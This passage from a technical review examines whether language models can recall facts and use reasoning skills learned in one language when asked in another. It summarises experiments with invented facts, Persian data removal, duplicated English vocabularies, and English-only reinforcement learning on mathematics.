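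Ten options would also allow a smaller test, since measuring an XLTR of about 0.8 to within 0.05 takes about 280 correct English answers with ten options and roughly 550 with yes/no questions.

The comparison also needs a control for format. A third group could train on English questions with the same layout but unrelated content, such as sorting words by length. Any improvement in that group on the Chinese questions about continents would come from learning how to answer, and researchers could subtract it from the other groups' gains. They should also report accuracy in each language before training, with and without written reasoning, because a low starting score may be a poor measure of what a model can do.

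Part of this design already exists, but only for facts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* compares a model's Persian accuracy on facts that it gets right in English with its accuracy on facts that it gets wrong. The model scored 39.9% in Persian on the facts it got right in English and 24.4% on the others, against a measured floor of 26.0% for a model without the knowledge. Facts that are easy in English might also be easy in Persian, so the paper repeats the comparison with the English base model, which hadn't had the continued pretraining in Persian. That model showed no gap, which is good evidence that the 39.9% reflects some transfer and not only easier questions.

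## Whether facts taught in one language can be recalled in another

The Persian experiment gives a clearer answer than most because its researchers decided what the model could read in Persian. In tests on finished models, including ECLeKTic, researchers have to guess which language the model learned a fact in. A few studies control this by teaching a model invented facts during fine-tuning, deleting real facts from the text used for continued pretraining, or mixing invented facts into pretraining.

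The three explanations lead to different predictions about a fact that appears only in English in a model's training data. If models store facts separately by language, the model should do no better than chance when asked in Chinese. If languages share the stored fact but it is hard to retrieve in Chinese, recall should be inconsistent and should improve when something connects the Chinese wording to the English. If comprehension is the limit, recall should be good in every language the model understands well.

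### Four hundred places that don't exist

Gao and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests, using their invented places and continents. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each target language. The German copy, for example, also learned about 200 of the places in German. This taught it how to answer German questions about continents, so it couldn't fail on the other 200 places just because the format was new.

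They distinguish three levels at which a model's knowledge might agree across languages. Performance is how well the model does in each language. Consistency is the share of its correct answers in, say, Chinese that it also gets right in English. Conductivity is whether it can retrieve in Chinese something it learned only in English. They measured performance and consistency with real facts about cities and historical figures, and conductivity with the invented places, using the cross-retrieval ratio:

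$$\text{XRR} = \max\left\{\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{en}}} - A_r,\ 0\right\}$$

Here $n_{\text{en}}$ is the number of questions the model answers correctly in English, $n_{\text{both}}$ is the number it answers correctly in both English and the target language, and $A_r$ is the chance rate, which is 0.05 with 20 continents.

| Model | German | French | Italian | Polish | Russian | Arabic | Hebrew | Japanese | Chinese |
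|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna v1.5 13B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| BLOOMZ-7B1-MT | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The best score was 0.135, for BLOOMZ in French, which means that of the places the model knew in English, it also got 18.5% right in French. All three models scored zero in Hebrew and Chinese. Baichuan2 scored zero in Chinese even though its developers built it mainly for English and Chinese, so poor comprehension can't explain every zero.

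The base version of LLaMA-2 scored 0.96 for consistency between Chinese and English but 0.02 for conductivity. Gao and colleagues infer that its answers agree because the same facts appeared in both languages' training text, not because knowledge passed from one to the other. The high consistency may be even weaker evidence of a link between the languages, because LLaMA-2 did nearly as well as ChatGPT on the English questions. It would probably have answered most of the questions it got right in Chinese correctly in English too, whether or not its knowledge in the two languages was connected.

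The test is hard because it combines several steps. To say which continent Sturmhain is in, the model has to identify Sturmhain as Tempest Hollow, recall that Tempest Hollow is in Vividora, and give Vividora's German name. The translation examples ran only from English to German, so the model has to reverse the first link, and language models that learn "A is B" often can't produce "B is A". Gao and colleagues added translations in the other direction, but this made no significant difference. They also replaced their light LoRA training with full fine-tuning in one model, which improved results in some languages, such as French and Polish, and worsened them in others.

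A small extra test asked for the year in which an invented city was founded, an answer that needs no translation. LLaMA-2-Chat's ratio rose to 0.26 in German but stayed at about 0.01 in Chinese. The need to translate answers therefore explains much of the failure in German but little of it in Chinese.

### Everyday words and a commercial model

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and later fine-tuning tests found more transfer. In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions and answers about an imaginary future. One asks how people track their health in 2048, and the answer is "genetic analytics". They avoided unusual names, so a model that can already translate "genetic analytics" into Danish has no new vocabulary to learn. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on all 100 in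 one language, in 12 passes, and then asked reworded versions of the questions in 17 languages.

After learning the answers in English, GPT-4o-mini got 97% right in English and 19% right in Zulu. Its accuracy fell in all the other languages too, though it transferred facts fairly easily among Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. The model had failed on these questions in every language before training, so the 19% shows that it could recall in Zulu some of the facts it had learned in English.

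Poor comprehension probably doesn't fully explain the Zulu result. When Wang and colleagues taught GPT-4o-mini the facts in a language with little training text and tested it in the same language, it scored about 80%, so it could evidently process questions and produce answers in such languages. But it may have been matching familiar Zulu words instead of understanding them, which would be easier after training in Zulu than after training in English.

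Wang and colleagues also taught the model contradictory answers in two languages. In one case it learned one set of answers in English and another in Turkmen, and 90% of its answers to the Danish questions then matched the English set. It hadn't been taught either set in Danish, so this result doesn't fit the idea that the model stores each language's facts strictly separately. Danish is a favourable case because it is closely related to English, and the average agreement with the English answers was 70.2%.

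Putting the new facts in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning the model on them, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiments and on ECLeKTic. A developer who wants a model to answer in Zulu from an English document would do better to put the document in the prompt than to fine-tune the model on it.

### Training on text that switches language

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for training that would narrow the gap. They first fine-tuned models in English on Wikipedia articles related to Harry Potter and on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, then tested them in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. Accuracy in English rose, and the models still did better in English than in the other four languages.

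The TOFU result is more useful than the Harry Potter one, because a model may have read about Harry Potter in French during pretraining. The fine-tuned models tended to reply in English whatever the language of the question, so Chua and colleagues scored the replies by their overlap with the English answer. This gave credit to a model that recalled the fact but stated it in English. The remaining gap therefore can't come from a failure to express the answer in French, and the models translate these languages well.

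To address this, they fine-tuned on text that switches between languages. They cut ordinary Wikipedia text into sentences or runs of a few words and translated each piece into a language picked at random from the five. Each piece appeared in only one language, so the text contained no matched translations and was no longer than the original.

Fine-tuning on a general Wikipedia sample treated this way improved scores on a Harry Potter quiz, although a keyword search found no Harry Potter characters or spells in the sample. Scores also rose in eleven languages absent from the training text, including Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Amharic. The training taught no relevant facts, so the models must already have had the knowledge behind the extra correct answers. This favours the access view but isn't conclusive, because English scores rose too and some of the gain may not come from better recall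 across languages.

The second test used MMLU questions with the question and each answer option in randomly chosen languages. GPT-4 fell from 81.8% on the English version to 68.6% on the mixed one. Llama-3-8B, given five worked examples in English, scored 65.0% on the English questions and 51.0% on the mixed ones. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on English text barely changed either score. Fine-tuning it on text that switched language at each sentence raised the mixed score to 54.5% and left the English score at 65.1%, closing about a quarter of the gap.

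Part of that gap, however, comes from how the models choose among options rather than from what they know. The models did worst when the correct option was the only one in a foreign language. When a single wrong option was in a foreign language, they did better than on the all-English version. They evidently avoid an option whose language differs from the rest, and training on mixed-language text may have weakened that habit without connecting any facts across languages.

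### Removing a person from the Persian internet

In fine-tuning, a model sees a new fact in a few artificial sentences. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, by Romina Oji and colleagues at Linköping University, instead tested real facts that a model had seen in ordinary English text. They started with an English model of 572 million weights, trained on 187 billion tokens, and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They mixed in some of the original English text to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned.

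The test covered 500 facts of 20 kinds, such as where Albert Einstein died (Princeton). For each fact, Oji and colleagues completed a Persian sentence with the correct answer and with four wrong ones, and counted the version to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. They chose wrong answers that were similar to the right one. For a capital, these included the country's largest other city and the capitals of neighbouring countries, and for an Iranian's birthplace, they were other big Iranian cities.

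Measured transfer depends a good deal on which wrong answers the model is offered. When Oji and colleagues drew them at random from answers to questions of the same kind, facts about Persian subjects seemed to transfer better than facts about world-famous ones (55.2% against 48.7%). A model can use a Persian name to rule out most foreign cities and pick an Iranian one without recalling anything about the person. With the harder wrong answers, the order reversed, to 25.0% for Persian subjects and 41.5% for world-famous ones.

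Guessing among five options should give 20%, but the English model scored 26.0% on the hard Persian version with no Persian training, so 26.0% is the realistic baseline. Oji and colleagues then trained versions of the model on differently edited Persian text.

| Persian text used for training | Persian accuracy | On facts right in English | On facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the English model) | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
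| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Sentences about the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

Deleting only the sentences that mention both Einstein and Princeton removed 0.6% of the text and left a lot of the Persian evidence in place. The model still got 30.1% right on facts it had missed in English, where there was presumably nothing to transfer. It had probably pieced them together from neighbouring sentences, much as Sindlinger and colleagues' models learned facts from scattered mentions. Deleting every sentence with Einstein's name lowered that figure to 24.4%, below the floor. This removed 8.5% of the text, but deleting a similar amount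 at random did no harm, so the drop came from losing the facts rather than from having less text.

Of the questions the bilingual model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian. Oji and colleagues conclude that transfer is real but very limited. The figure probably understates transfer, because some of the correct English answers were guesses. A model trained only on Persian got 32.8% of the English questions right. If guessing alone gives that score, the bilingual model knew about 140 of the 500 facts, although it answered 258 correctly in English. It got 103 of those 258 right in Persian, about 36 more than guessing would give. Counting the recalled facts that it would have guessed correctly anyway, it recalled nearly 50 of the 140, or about a third. This estimate is rough, and it would be lower if the same superficial clues led to the right answer in both languages.

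Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in the English text. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions scored near the floor, and those with 100,000 to 10 million scored 46–51%. Even for subjects with over a million English mentions, the model trained on the complete Persian text scored 82%, against 51%. Persian subjects are rare in English, with a median of 284 mentions compared with 196,000 for the others, which is enough to explain why facts about them hardly transferred.

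If facts were stored separately by language, accuracy of a third would be unexpected, since the model had no Persian sentence about any of these people. But the experiment is also a hard test of the access view. Deleting every mention of Einstein deletes the Persian spelling of his name, so the model has to recognise him from letters it has never seen in that order. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, taught their models the translated names. Accuracy fell further when neutral sentences put the name back without the facts, but those sentences didn't connect the Persian name to the English one. Nobody has yet tested access directly by telling the model in Persian only that this is the man English speakers call Albert Einstein.

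### Counting what a foreign sentence is worth

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 360 million and 7 billion weights from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic text. They added 2,048 invented facts to the text, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. GPT-5.5-mini wrote 200 to 300 short texts per fact and language, including advertisements, forum replies and news items. The researchers then tested the models with questions such as whether Arqous comes from celery, carrot, parsley or spinach stalks.

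They divided the facts into 16 groups and gave each group its own combination of exposures, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 sightings in English and the same choices in Arabic. Then they fitted a straight-line model of accuracy across all the facts:

$$\text{accuracy in } A = c + b_A\,n_A + b_B\,n_B + \text{error}$$

$$\text{CL}_{\text{eq}} = 100 \times \frac{b_B}{b_A}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ count how many times the model was exposed to a fact in languages $A$ and $B$, and $c$ is its accuracy with no exposure. The slopes $b_A$ and $b_B$ measure how much one more exposure in each language adds to accuracy in language $A$. The cross-lingual equivalence score is the ratio $b_B/b_A$, expressed as a percentage. Gaber and colleagues average the scores for transfer from $B$ to $A$ and from $A$ to $B$.

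In the smaller English–Arabic model, seeing a fact 1,000 times in English raised accuracy in English by 49 percentage points. Seeing it 1,000 times in Arabic raised accuracy in English by 0.3 points, or 0.6% as much. Averaged over both directions, this ratio was 0.9%. It was 1.9% for English with Russian and 5.9% for the 7-billion-weight English–Arabic model.

Dividing by the native slope makes the score fairer than raw accuracy, because a model that is better at learning everything raises both slopes. But the score is noisy. The 95% interval for the 0.9% runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so the difference between 0.9% and 5.9% might be chance. The experiment does show that, at both sizes, an Arabic sentence barely helped the model answer a question in English.

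Gaber and colleagues also tried swapping some words in the training text for their translations, which gave at best 2.2%, and adding a training objective that rewards similar internal activity for matching English and Arabic passages, which gave at best 2.5%. Mixing languages had improved results for Chua and colleagues, but they fine-tuned already trained models in languages that share an alphabet, and they didn't test whether a newly taught fact could be recalled in another language.

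### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in grammar, vocabulary, subject matter and script, and any of these differences might prevent a model from recalling in one language a fact it learned in the other. To separate these factors, Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic with a second copy of English. The two copies had the same text, divided into tokens in the same way, but every token had a different identity number in the second copy. The word "celery" in one copy was therefore as different from "celery" in the other as from any unrelated word.

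The score was −2.6%, which is zero within the margin of error, so the model learned the two copies of English separately. It was −1.5% for a model with 7 billion weights, and −0.1% when both copies had exactly the same text apart from the invented facts.

This result is hard to reconcile with the comprehension view as a general account, since the model understood both copies equally well. It also shows that facts can end up separate without any difference in culture or grammar. It is less decisive between the separate-storage and access views, because the score would be the same if the model had a record of Arqous that questions in the other copy never reached. But the model seems to have no route from those questions to such a record. Gaber and colleagues compared the two vocabularies inside the model and found similar overall structures but no correspondence between the matching words.

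A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 960 entries in the smaller model. Gaber and colleagues then forced matching tokens in different copies to share some of these entries.

| How the two copies of English were linked | Score |
|---|---|
| Not linked | −2.6% |
| 20% of each embedding shared | 8.6% |
| 50% shared | 82.7% |
| 90% shared | 95.8% |
| Embeddings identical at the start, then free to change | 78.6% |

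Sharing half of each embedding made a sentence in one copy worth about four fifths of a sentence in the other. Starting with identical embeddings also worked well but not perfectly, because training made the embeddings of matching tokens diverge. The measure can come close to 100%, as the 95.8% result shows, so the low scores elsewhere reflect the models rather than a fault in the measure.

Real language pairs are less isolated than these copies, because web pages quote foreign names, use the same digits and sometimes include translations of each other.

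### Writing Arabic in English words

If separate tokens are the obstacle, giving Arabic the same tokens as English should help. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent from a large dictionary, while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. For example, one Arabic sentence becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". They converted words missing from the dictionary into Latin script using a fixed letter-by-letter mapping. A program can reverse the process, so users would still read and write ordinary Arabic.

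The score rose from 0.9% to 12.6% in the smaller model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the larger one. For Russian it rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. Two controls show that the meaning of the tokens matters. Shuffling the dictionary, so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English one, gave a score of 3.0%. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters without translating it gave −0.3%, which fits the earlier finding that changing a language's script doesn't by itself connect it to English.

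Shared tokens therefore help, but 12.6% is far below the 82.7% that half-shared embeddings gave the two copies of English. When Gaber and colleagues shared only half of each embedding between English and the translated Arabic, the score was 1.7%. Something other than tokens must limit recall between real languages. Unfamiliar names may be part of the reason. An invented word such as Arqous isn't in any dictionary, so its converted Arabic spelling may still look unlike the English one. But names can't be the whole reason, because the translation method raised the score only from 1.3% to 8.7% on a second set of facts, about people with common first and last names.

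The estimated gain also depends on the statistical model. Accuracy rises fast over the first few hundred sightings of a fact and then levels off, which a straight line fits badly. A curved model fits better and gives an estimated transfer rate of 0.49% with the translation method and 0.15% without it. At the higher rate, a thousand Arabic sightings are worth about five English ones. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curved model's parameters can trade off against each other, which makes its estimate of transfer unreliable. Both models rank the main conditions in nearly the same order, so the finding that very little transfers without shared tokens is more reliable than the 12.6% figure. Each result comes from a single training run.

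### Why some models keep languages apart

A shared alphabet helped in the tests on finished models, and Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*. They trained many tiny models (about 2 million weights) on artificial facts about where and when people were born and died. The two "languages" used different sentence patterns but the same names, cities and years. Every model recalled more than 99% of the facts in the language it had learned them in, but recall in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

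Models were bad at recalling facts across languages when a sentence's language was easy to recognise and helped them guess the answer. Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so a model can improve its early guesses by noticing the language, before it has learned any facts about individuals. If it learns to separate the languages first, it then learns the facts separately for each language.

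Blum and colleagues added new facts until each city or year appeared equally often in the two languages, which made the language less useful for predicting the answer. Recall across languages improved, although none of the new facts appeared in both. Recall also improved when they made the language harder to recognise by having the model read letter by letter instead of word by word. Some of this gain disappeared when they put one language in capitals, which made it recognisable from its letters.

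On this account, a script such as Greek or Persian keeps facts separate because it makes the language easy to identify. The two copies of English are the extreme case, since a single token distinguishes them. Blum and colleagues' models recalled at least 40% of facts across languages, much more than Gaber and colleagues' did, probably because the names and answers were the same tokens in both languages. Spanish and English often share names in this way, unlike English and Arabic.

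### From pretraining to fine-tuning

In the pretraining experiments, models learn facts while they are still learning their languages. A finished model can usually translate before it is fine-tuned in English, so it can use whatever connections already exist between its languages to recall new English facts in the others. This is presumably why GPT-4o-mini could answer Danish questions with facts it had learned only in English, while Gaber and colleagues' models got almost nothing from the other language.

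Fine-tuning probably can't do much to build connections between languages that are missing after pretraining. The LoRA training that Gao and colleagues used changes the attention layers, where a model combines information from different tokens, but not the embeddings. If the model didn't link 鳄鱼 and "crocodile" during pretraining, English examples about crocodiles won't link them. Chua and colleagues' mixed-language text is a partial exception because it includes the other languages.

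Gao and colleagues' low ratios may partly reflect a weakness of fine-tuning that also appears within a single language. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes a "Knowing–Using Gap", in which a fine-tuned model can repeat a new fact well before it can use it, and sometimes never learns to use it. A model might memorise that Tempest Hollow lies in Vividora and still be unable to combine this with anything else, even in English. A useful control would give each invented place a second English name and ask about the place by that name. If the model also failed there, the problem would be combining new facts rather than changing language.

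Gao and colleagues' invented facts would also allow a cleaner test than ECLeKTic of whether a model can recall in one language what it learned in another. Diskind and colleagues recovered many missing answers by letting a model translate the question and reason in another language, but they couldn't be sure which languages the model had seen each fact in. A researcher using the invented facts would know that they had appeared only in English. If a model fails a question in German but answers it correctly after translating it into English, it learned the fact but didn't recall it from the German wording.

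## Whether harder reasoning trained in English carries over

The KFRD questions take one to three steps, and Hu and colleagues' models had to answer them without writing out any working. School word problems take several steps, and solutions to competition problems can take pages. Since 2025, several teams have fine-tuned models on such problems in one language and tested them in others, letting the models write out their reasoning before answering.

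### School mathematics in ten languages

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *TAPO*, compared SFT with RL in *Beyond English-Centric Training*. They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a small pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned, and translated English mathematics problems and their solutions into other languages. For each language they trained one copy of the model with SFT on the worked solutions and another with GRPO, the RL method. Both methods adjusted every weight in the model. The table gives the percentage of MGSM school problems each copy solved, averaged over six runs.

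| Training | English | German | Thai | Bengali | Swahili | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 33.5 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 31.8 |
| SFT in English | 64.7 | 50.7 | 44.1 | 26.2 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| RL in English | 85.8 | 70.8 | 61.0 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 62.7 |
| SFT in German | 63.9 | 57.5 | 47.6 | 28.8 | 8.4 | 46.3 |
| RL in German | 91.0 | 80.5 | 75.3 | 63.3 | 15.9 | 71.5 |

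English training clearly helped with multi-step problems in other languages, and RL helped much more than SFT. The effect of SFT also varied widely by language. On MMath500, a harder test in six languages, English SFT raised the German score from 16.3% to 56.0%, left the Japanese score at about 18% and lowered the Chinese score from 38.9% to 33.6%.

SFT was weak partly because of the solutions the model had to copy. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned on correct solutions written by the model they had trained with RL in German. The resulting model averaged 66.8% on MGSM, closing about four fifths of the gap between German SFT and German RL. Imitation evidently works much better when the solutions come from a similar model.

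### A new skill or one the model already had

English SFT raised the English score on MGSM by 1.3 points, or about three questions in 250, while German rose by 17 points and Bengali by 25. The English gain is too small to explain the German one. The model must also have already understood many of the Bengali problems and known the arithmetic, since English solutions can't have taught it to read Bengali. One likely reason it failed those problems before is that a model with no fine-tuning often rambles or never states a final answer in the form the scoring program looks for.

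Swahili scores stayed flat after training on English problems, as one would expect if the model could barely read Swahili. *TAPO* raised Qwen2.5-3B's Swahili score by 26 points by training on Swahili problems, so a model of this size can improve in the language.

RL in English looks more like teaching a new skill, since the English score rose by 22 points. But Huang and colleagues also report how often at least one of six attempts at an MMath500 problem was right.

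| | English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before training | 49.1 | 16.3 | 17.4 |
| One attempt, after RL in English | 62.7 | 50.9 | 54.2 |
| Any of six attempts, before training | 75.8 | 48.1 | 44.9 |
| Any of six attempts, after RL in English | 78.8 | 73.9 | 75.4 |

Before training, the model solved 75.8% of the problems in English when given six tries, and RL raised this by only three points. Training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. In German and Japanese, the six-try score rose to about 75%, almost exactly the English score before training. On this evidence, English RL let the model use an ability it already had in English when solving problems in German and Japanese.

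This result is useful to developers and suggests that the languages share something. But it is weaker evidence of shared reasoning than a newly learned skill appearing in Japanese would be, because some of what the model learned from the English examples may just be how to set out an answer.

The flat English score is also specific to one model and one test. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with SmolLM3-3B-Base, English SFT raised the English score from 29.3% to 60.3% and the average over ten languages from 19.0% to 38.6%. RL in English raised the average to 64.6%.

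Longer training on harder problems can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, at least in English. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 45,000 competition-level problems with solutions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-8B-Base on 90,000. They counted a model as able to solve a test problem if any of 224 attempts was right. The attempts covered the English original, paraphrases, versions with different numbers and translations into five languages. Before fine-tuning, both models could already solve at least 98% of the easier AMC problems, so training could only make correct answers more frequent. On the harder AIME problems, the share they could solve rose from 47% to 77% for the smaller model and from 55% to 83% for the larger.

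Lucky guesses probably make these gains look smaller than they are. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that gives many different answers will sometimes be right by chance. The untrained 4B model gave 26 different answers per problem in 48 attempts, compared with 8 after training.

The mostly English training also raised scores in every non-English language that Li and colleagues tested, by 4 to 49 points when the model had 16 attempts at each problem. The largest gain was in Icelandic, from 23% to 72% with the 8B model. Swahili scores improved but remained the lowest by a wide margin. The multilingual scores combine AMC and AIME problems, so they don't show how much of the gain came from hard problems the model had newly learned to solve.

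### How much transfer varies between models

Yang, Wu and colleagues used much less training in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025, revised 2026). They ran GRPO on 1,000 English competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested the models in eleven languages. Correct answers made up 80% of the reward, and the rest came from using the right format and replying in the language of the question. The test prompts also told the model to reply in that language.

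The result depended heavily on the starting model. The scores are averages over eleven languages and four tests: MATH500, two years of AIME, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Starting model | Before | After GRPO in English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 12.00% | 22.45% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.25% | 19.37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.45% | 23.51% |

The base model gained ten points, reaching the same score that its fine-tuned version, the Instruct model, had started with. Its gain may therefore mostly reflect abilities that ordinary fine-tuning also brings out. The Instruct model had fewer such abilities left to bring out and gained only one point.

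The gains also varied with model size and family. On MATH500, the Instruct model with 1.5 billion weights gained an average of 13.3 points in the ten languages it hadn't trained in, while the 7-billion-weight version gained 3.2. In Tibetan, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 0.8% to 15.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 10.4% to 13.6%.

Yang and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same 1,000 problems, starting both from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SFT raised the English MATH500 score from 74.8% to 76.8%, but the average over all eleven languages stayed at about 51%, and the average for Bengali, Swahili and Telugu fell from 27.4% to 22.1%. GRPO raised the English score to 79.2%, the overall average to 54.2% and the average for those three languages to 29.5%. RL again did better than SFT, but by a much smaller margin than in the experiments on base models.

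### An index that flatters low scores

To compare gains across languages, Yang and colleagues use the Multilingual Transferability Index (MTI). If a model's accuracy in language $l$ is $A_l$ before training and $A'_l$ after it, the relative gain and the index are

$$\Delta R_l = \frac{A'_l - A_l}{A_l}, \qquad \text{MTI}_l = \frac{\Delta R_l}{\Delta R_{\text{train}}}$$

where $\Delta R_{\text{train}}$ is the relative gain in the training language. They average the index over the tests. An MTI of 1 means that a language improved by the same proportion as the training language.

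Dividing by the starting score makes a small gain look large when the starting score is low. After GRPO in English, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MATH500 score rose from 74.8% to 79.2% in English, or 22 more correct answers out of 500. In Swahili it rose from 18.0% to 19.4%, or 7 more. The relative gains are 4.4/74.8 = 5.9% and 1.4/18.0 = 7.8%, so the MTI for Swahili, the ratio of the two, is 1.32. This means Swahili improved more than English by this measure, with less than a third as many new correct answers. If Swahili had started at 2.0% and gained the same 7 answers, its MTI would have been about 12.

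Dividing each gain by the room left for improvement (100% minus the starting score), as Huang and colleagues do, gives the opposite impression. English then gains 4.4 of a possible 25.2 points (17.5%) and Swahili 1.4 of a possible 82.0 (1.7%), a Swahili-to-English ratio of 0.10. When Yang and colleagues recalculated their average index this way, it fell from 1.16 to 0.40.

They acknowledge the problem and use MTI only to supplement accuracy. That problem explains why the Instruct model had the highest final accuracy but the lowest MTI, at 1.23, compared with 1.95 for the base model and 2.12 for the mathematics model. A developer choosing a model for Swahili speakers should look at the Swahili accuracy.

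### Science questions that also need facts

English mathematics training can't teach a model chemistry, so science questions might show whether better reasoning helps a model use the facts it already has. Huang and colleagues tested this on MGPQA-D, a set of translations of the 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in GPQA-Diamond. Supervised fine-tuning in English lowered accuracy in all three languages tested, while reinforcement learning in English raised it.

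| Training | English | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| SFT in English | 12.5% | 5.1% | 11.7% |
| RL in English | 30.0% | 23.5% | 25.2% |

Each question has four options, however, so random guessing would score 25%. The untrained model scored lower, presumably because many of its replies contained no usable answer, and the scores after SFT suggest that such replies became more common. RL raised the average to 26.2%, about the same as guessing. Even the 30% in English is within the margin of error of guessing on 198 questions. The table is therefore better evidence of whether the model answers at all than of how good it is at science.

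Yang and colleagues found similar results on the same questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average score across eleven languages rose from 19.8% to 27.2% after RL in English. The average for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already answered properly before this training, fell from 29.7% to 28.5%.

The MMLU-ProX-Lite exam, which has up to ten options per question, is a little more informative. Huang and colleagues' base model averaged 5.0% across English, Chinese and German, compared with 22.0% after English SFT and 32.6% after English RL. Both trained models scored well above chance, and the mathematics problems can't have supplied the knowledge the exam tests. Much of the rise must come from learning to give an answer, since guessing alone would have doubled the base model's score.

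### Which language the model thinks in

If a model reasons in English even when the question is in another language, English training directly improves the reasoning, which is the longest part of the work. Only the skills of reading the question and writing the final reply have to transfer across languages. If the model reasons in Thai, its reasoning skill has to transfer too.

This probably explains why RL in German beat RL in English in the ten-language comparison, even on English questions. Huang and colleagues checked which language the models replied in on MMath500, then tried to control it with an instruction in the prompt and with a reward for replying in the language of the question.

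| RL training | German questions answered in German | Average accuracy over six languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96.2% | 55.7% |
| German | 0.0% | 61.4% |
| German, with instruction | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| German, with instruction and reward | 99.9% | 52.0% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Chinese, with instruction | 97.3% | 53.7% |
| Chinese, with instruction and reward | 98.9% | 53.9% |

Accuracy varied with the language of the reply. Every model that stopped answering in German scored 60% or more, while every model that kept answering in German scored below 56%. The instruction lowered the German-trained model's score by only a point, but that model ignored it on German questions.

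RL on German problems rewards a model for switching to whatever language it reasons in best, which seems to have been mostly English. RL on English problems doesn't reward switching, because the model already reasons in English, so it kept answering German questions in German. Huang and colleagues suggest that German's complex grammar may also have encouraged more general strategies, but their own control experiment makes that explanation unnecessary. The switch also makes it harder to interpret why imitating the German-trained model's solutions worked so well, since those solutions were presumably in English too.

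Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when a model was told to reply in the language of the question. Their model trained only in English averaged 54.2% on MATH500 with that instruction and 57.8% without it. Without the instruction, 76% of its replies were in the wrong language.

Adding Russian translations of the same 1,000 problems to the training data raised average accuracy from 54.24% to 57.87%, compared with 55.82% for a model trained on twice as many English problems. With three times the data, English alone reached 57.13%, and English with Russian and French reached 58.38%. Adding languages therefore helped, but the advantage shrank as the amount of training data grew, and differences of one or two points may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

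Adding Russian examples raised the model's score to almost exactly what the English-only model reached when it could switch to English. The Russian examples may mainly have taught the model to reason competently outside English, without adding much mathematical skill. The model improved most in the languages where it was weak. Its average score across Bengali, Swahili and Telugu rose from 29.5% to 36.3%, although none of them was in the training data. Using the same problems in English and Russian gave a score about one point higher than using different problems.

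In a much larger study, *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) held the reasoning language fixed. They trained nine models on generated puzzles in one of eleven languages and rewarded them for reasoning in English whatever the puzzle's language. The advantage of training in German rather than English shrank to about one point on average, which fits the view that the larger gap came from the switch to English.

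Under these conditions, transfer was nearly complete for models that started with no fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 49.9 points on easy mathematics in the language it was trained in and 49.3 points in the others. On the harder levels of PolyMath, it gained 17.2 and 17.0 points respectively. When the model can reason in English, harder reasoning therefore transfers between languages about as well as easier reasoning. Transfer was weaker for the puzzles themselves. Training in Swahili raised Swahili scores by 32.2 points, while training in Telugu, the next-best language, raised them by 20.5.

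Models that had already learned to reason well sometimes got worse. The finished version of Qwen3-8B lost 14 points on hard mathematics in its training language and 18 in the others. Training only on English problems mostly prevented such losses, but a mixture of all eleven languages, including English, was less effective, and some models still had large losses. *IRIS* (2026) also reports that English data stabilises RL for Hindi and Marathi mathematics, and calls that data necessary. This seems too strong, since Dobler and colleagues' models improved a great deal on their puzzles after training only in Thai or Bengali.

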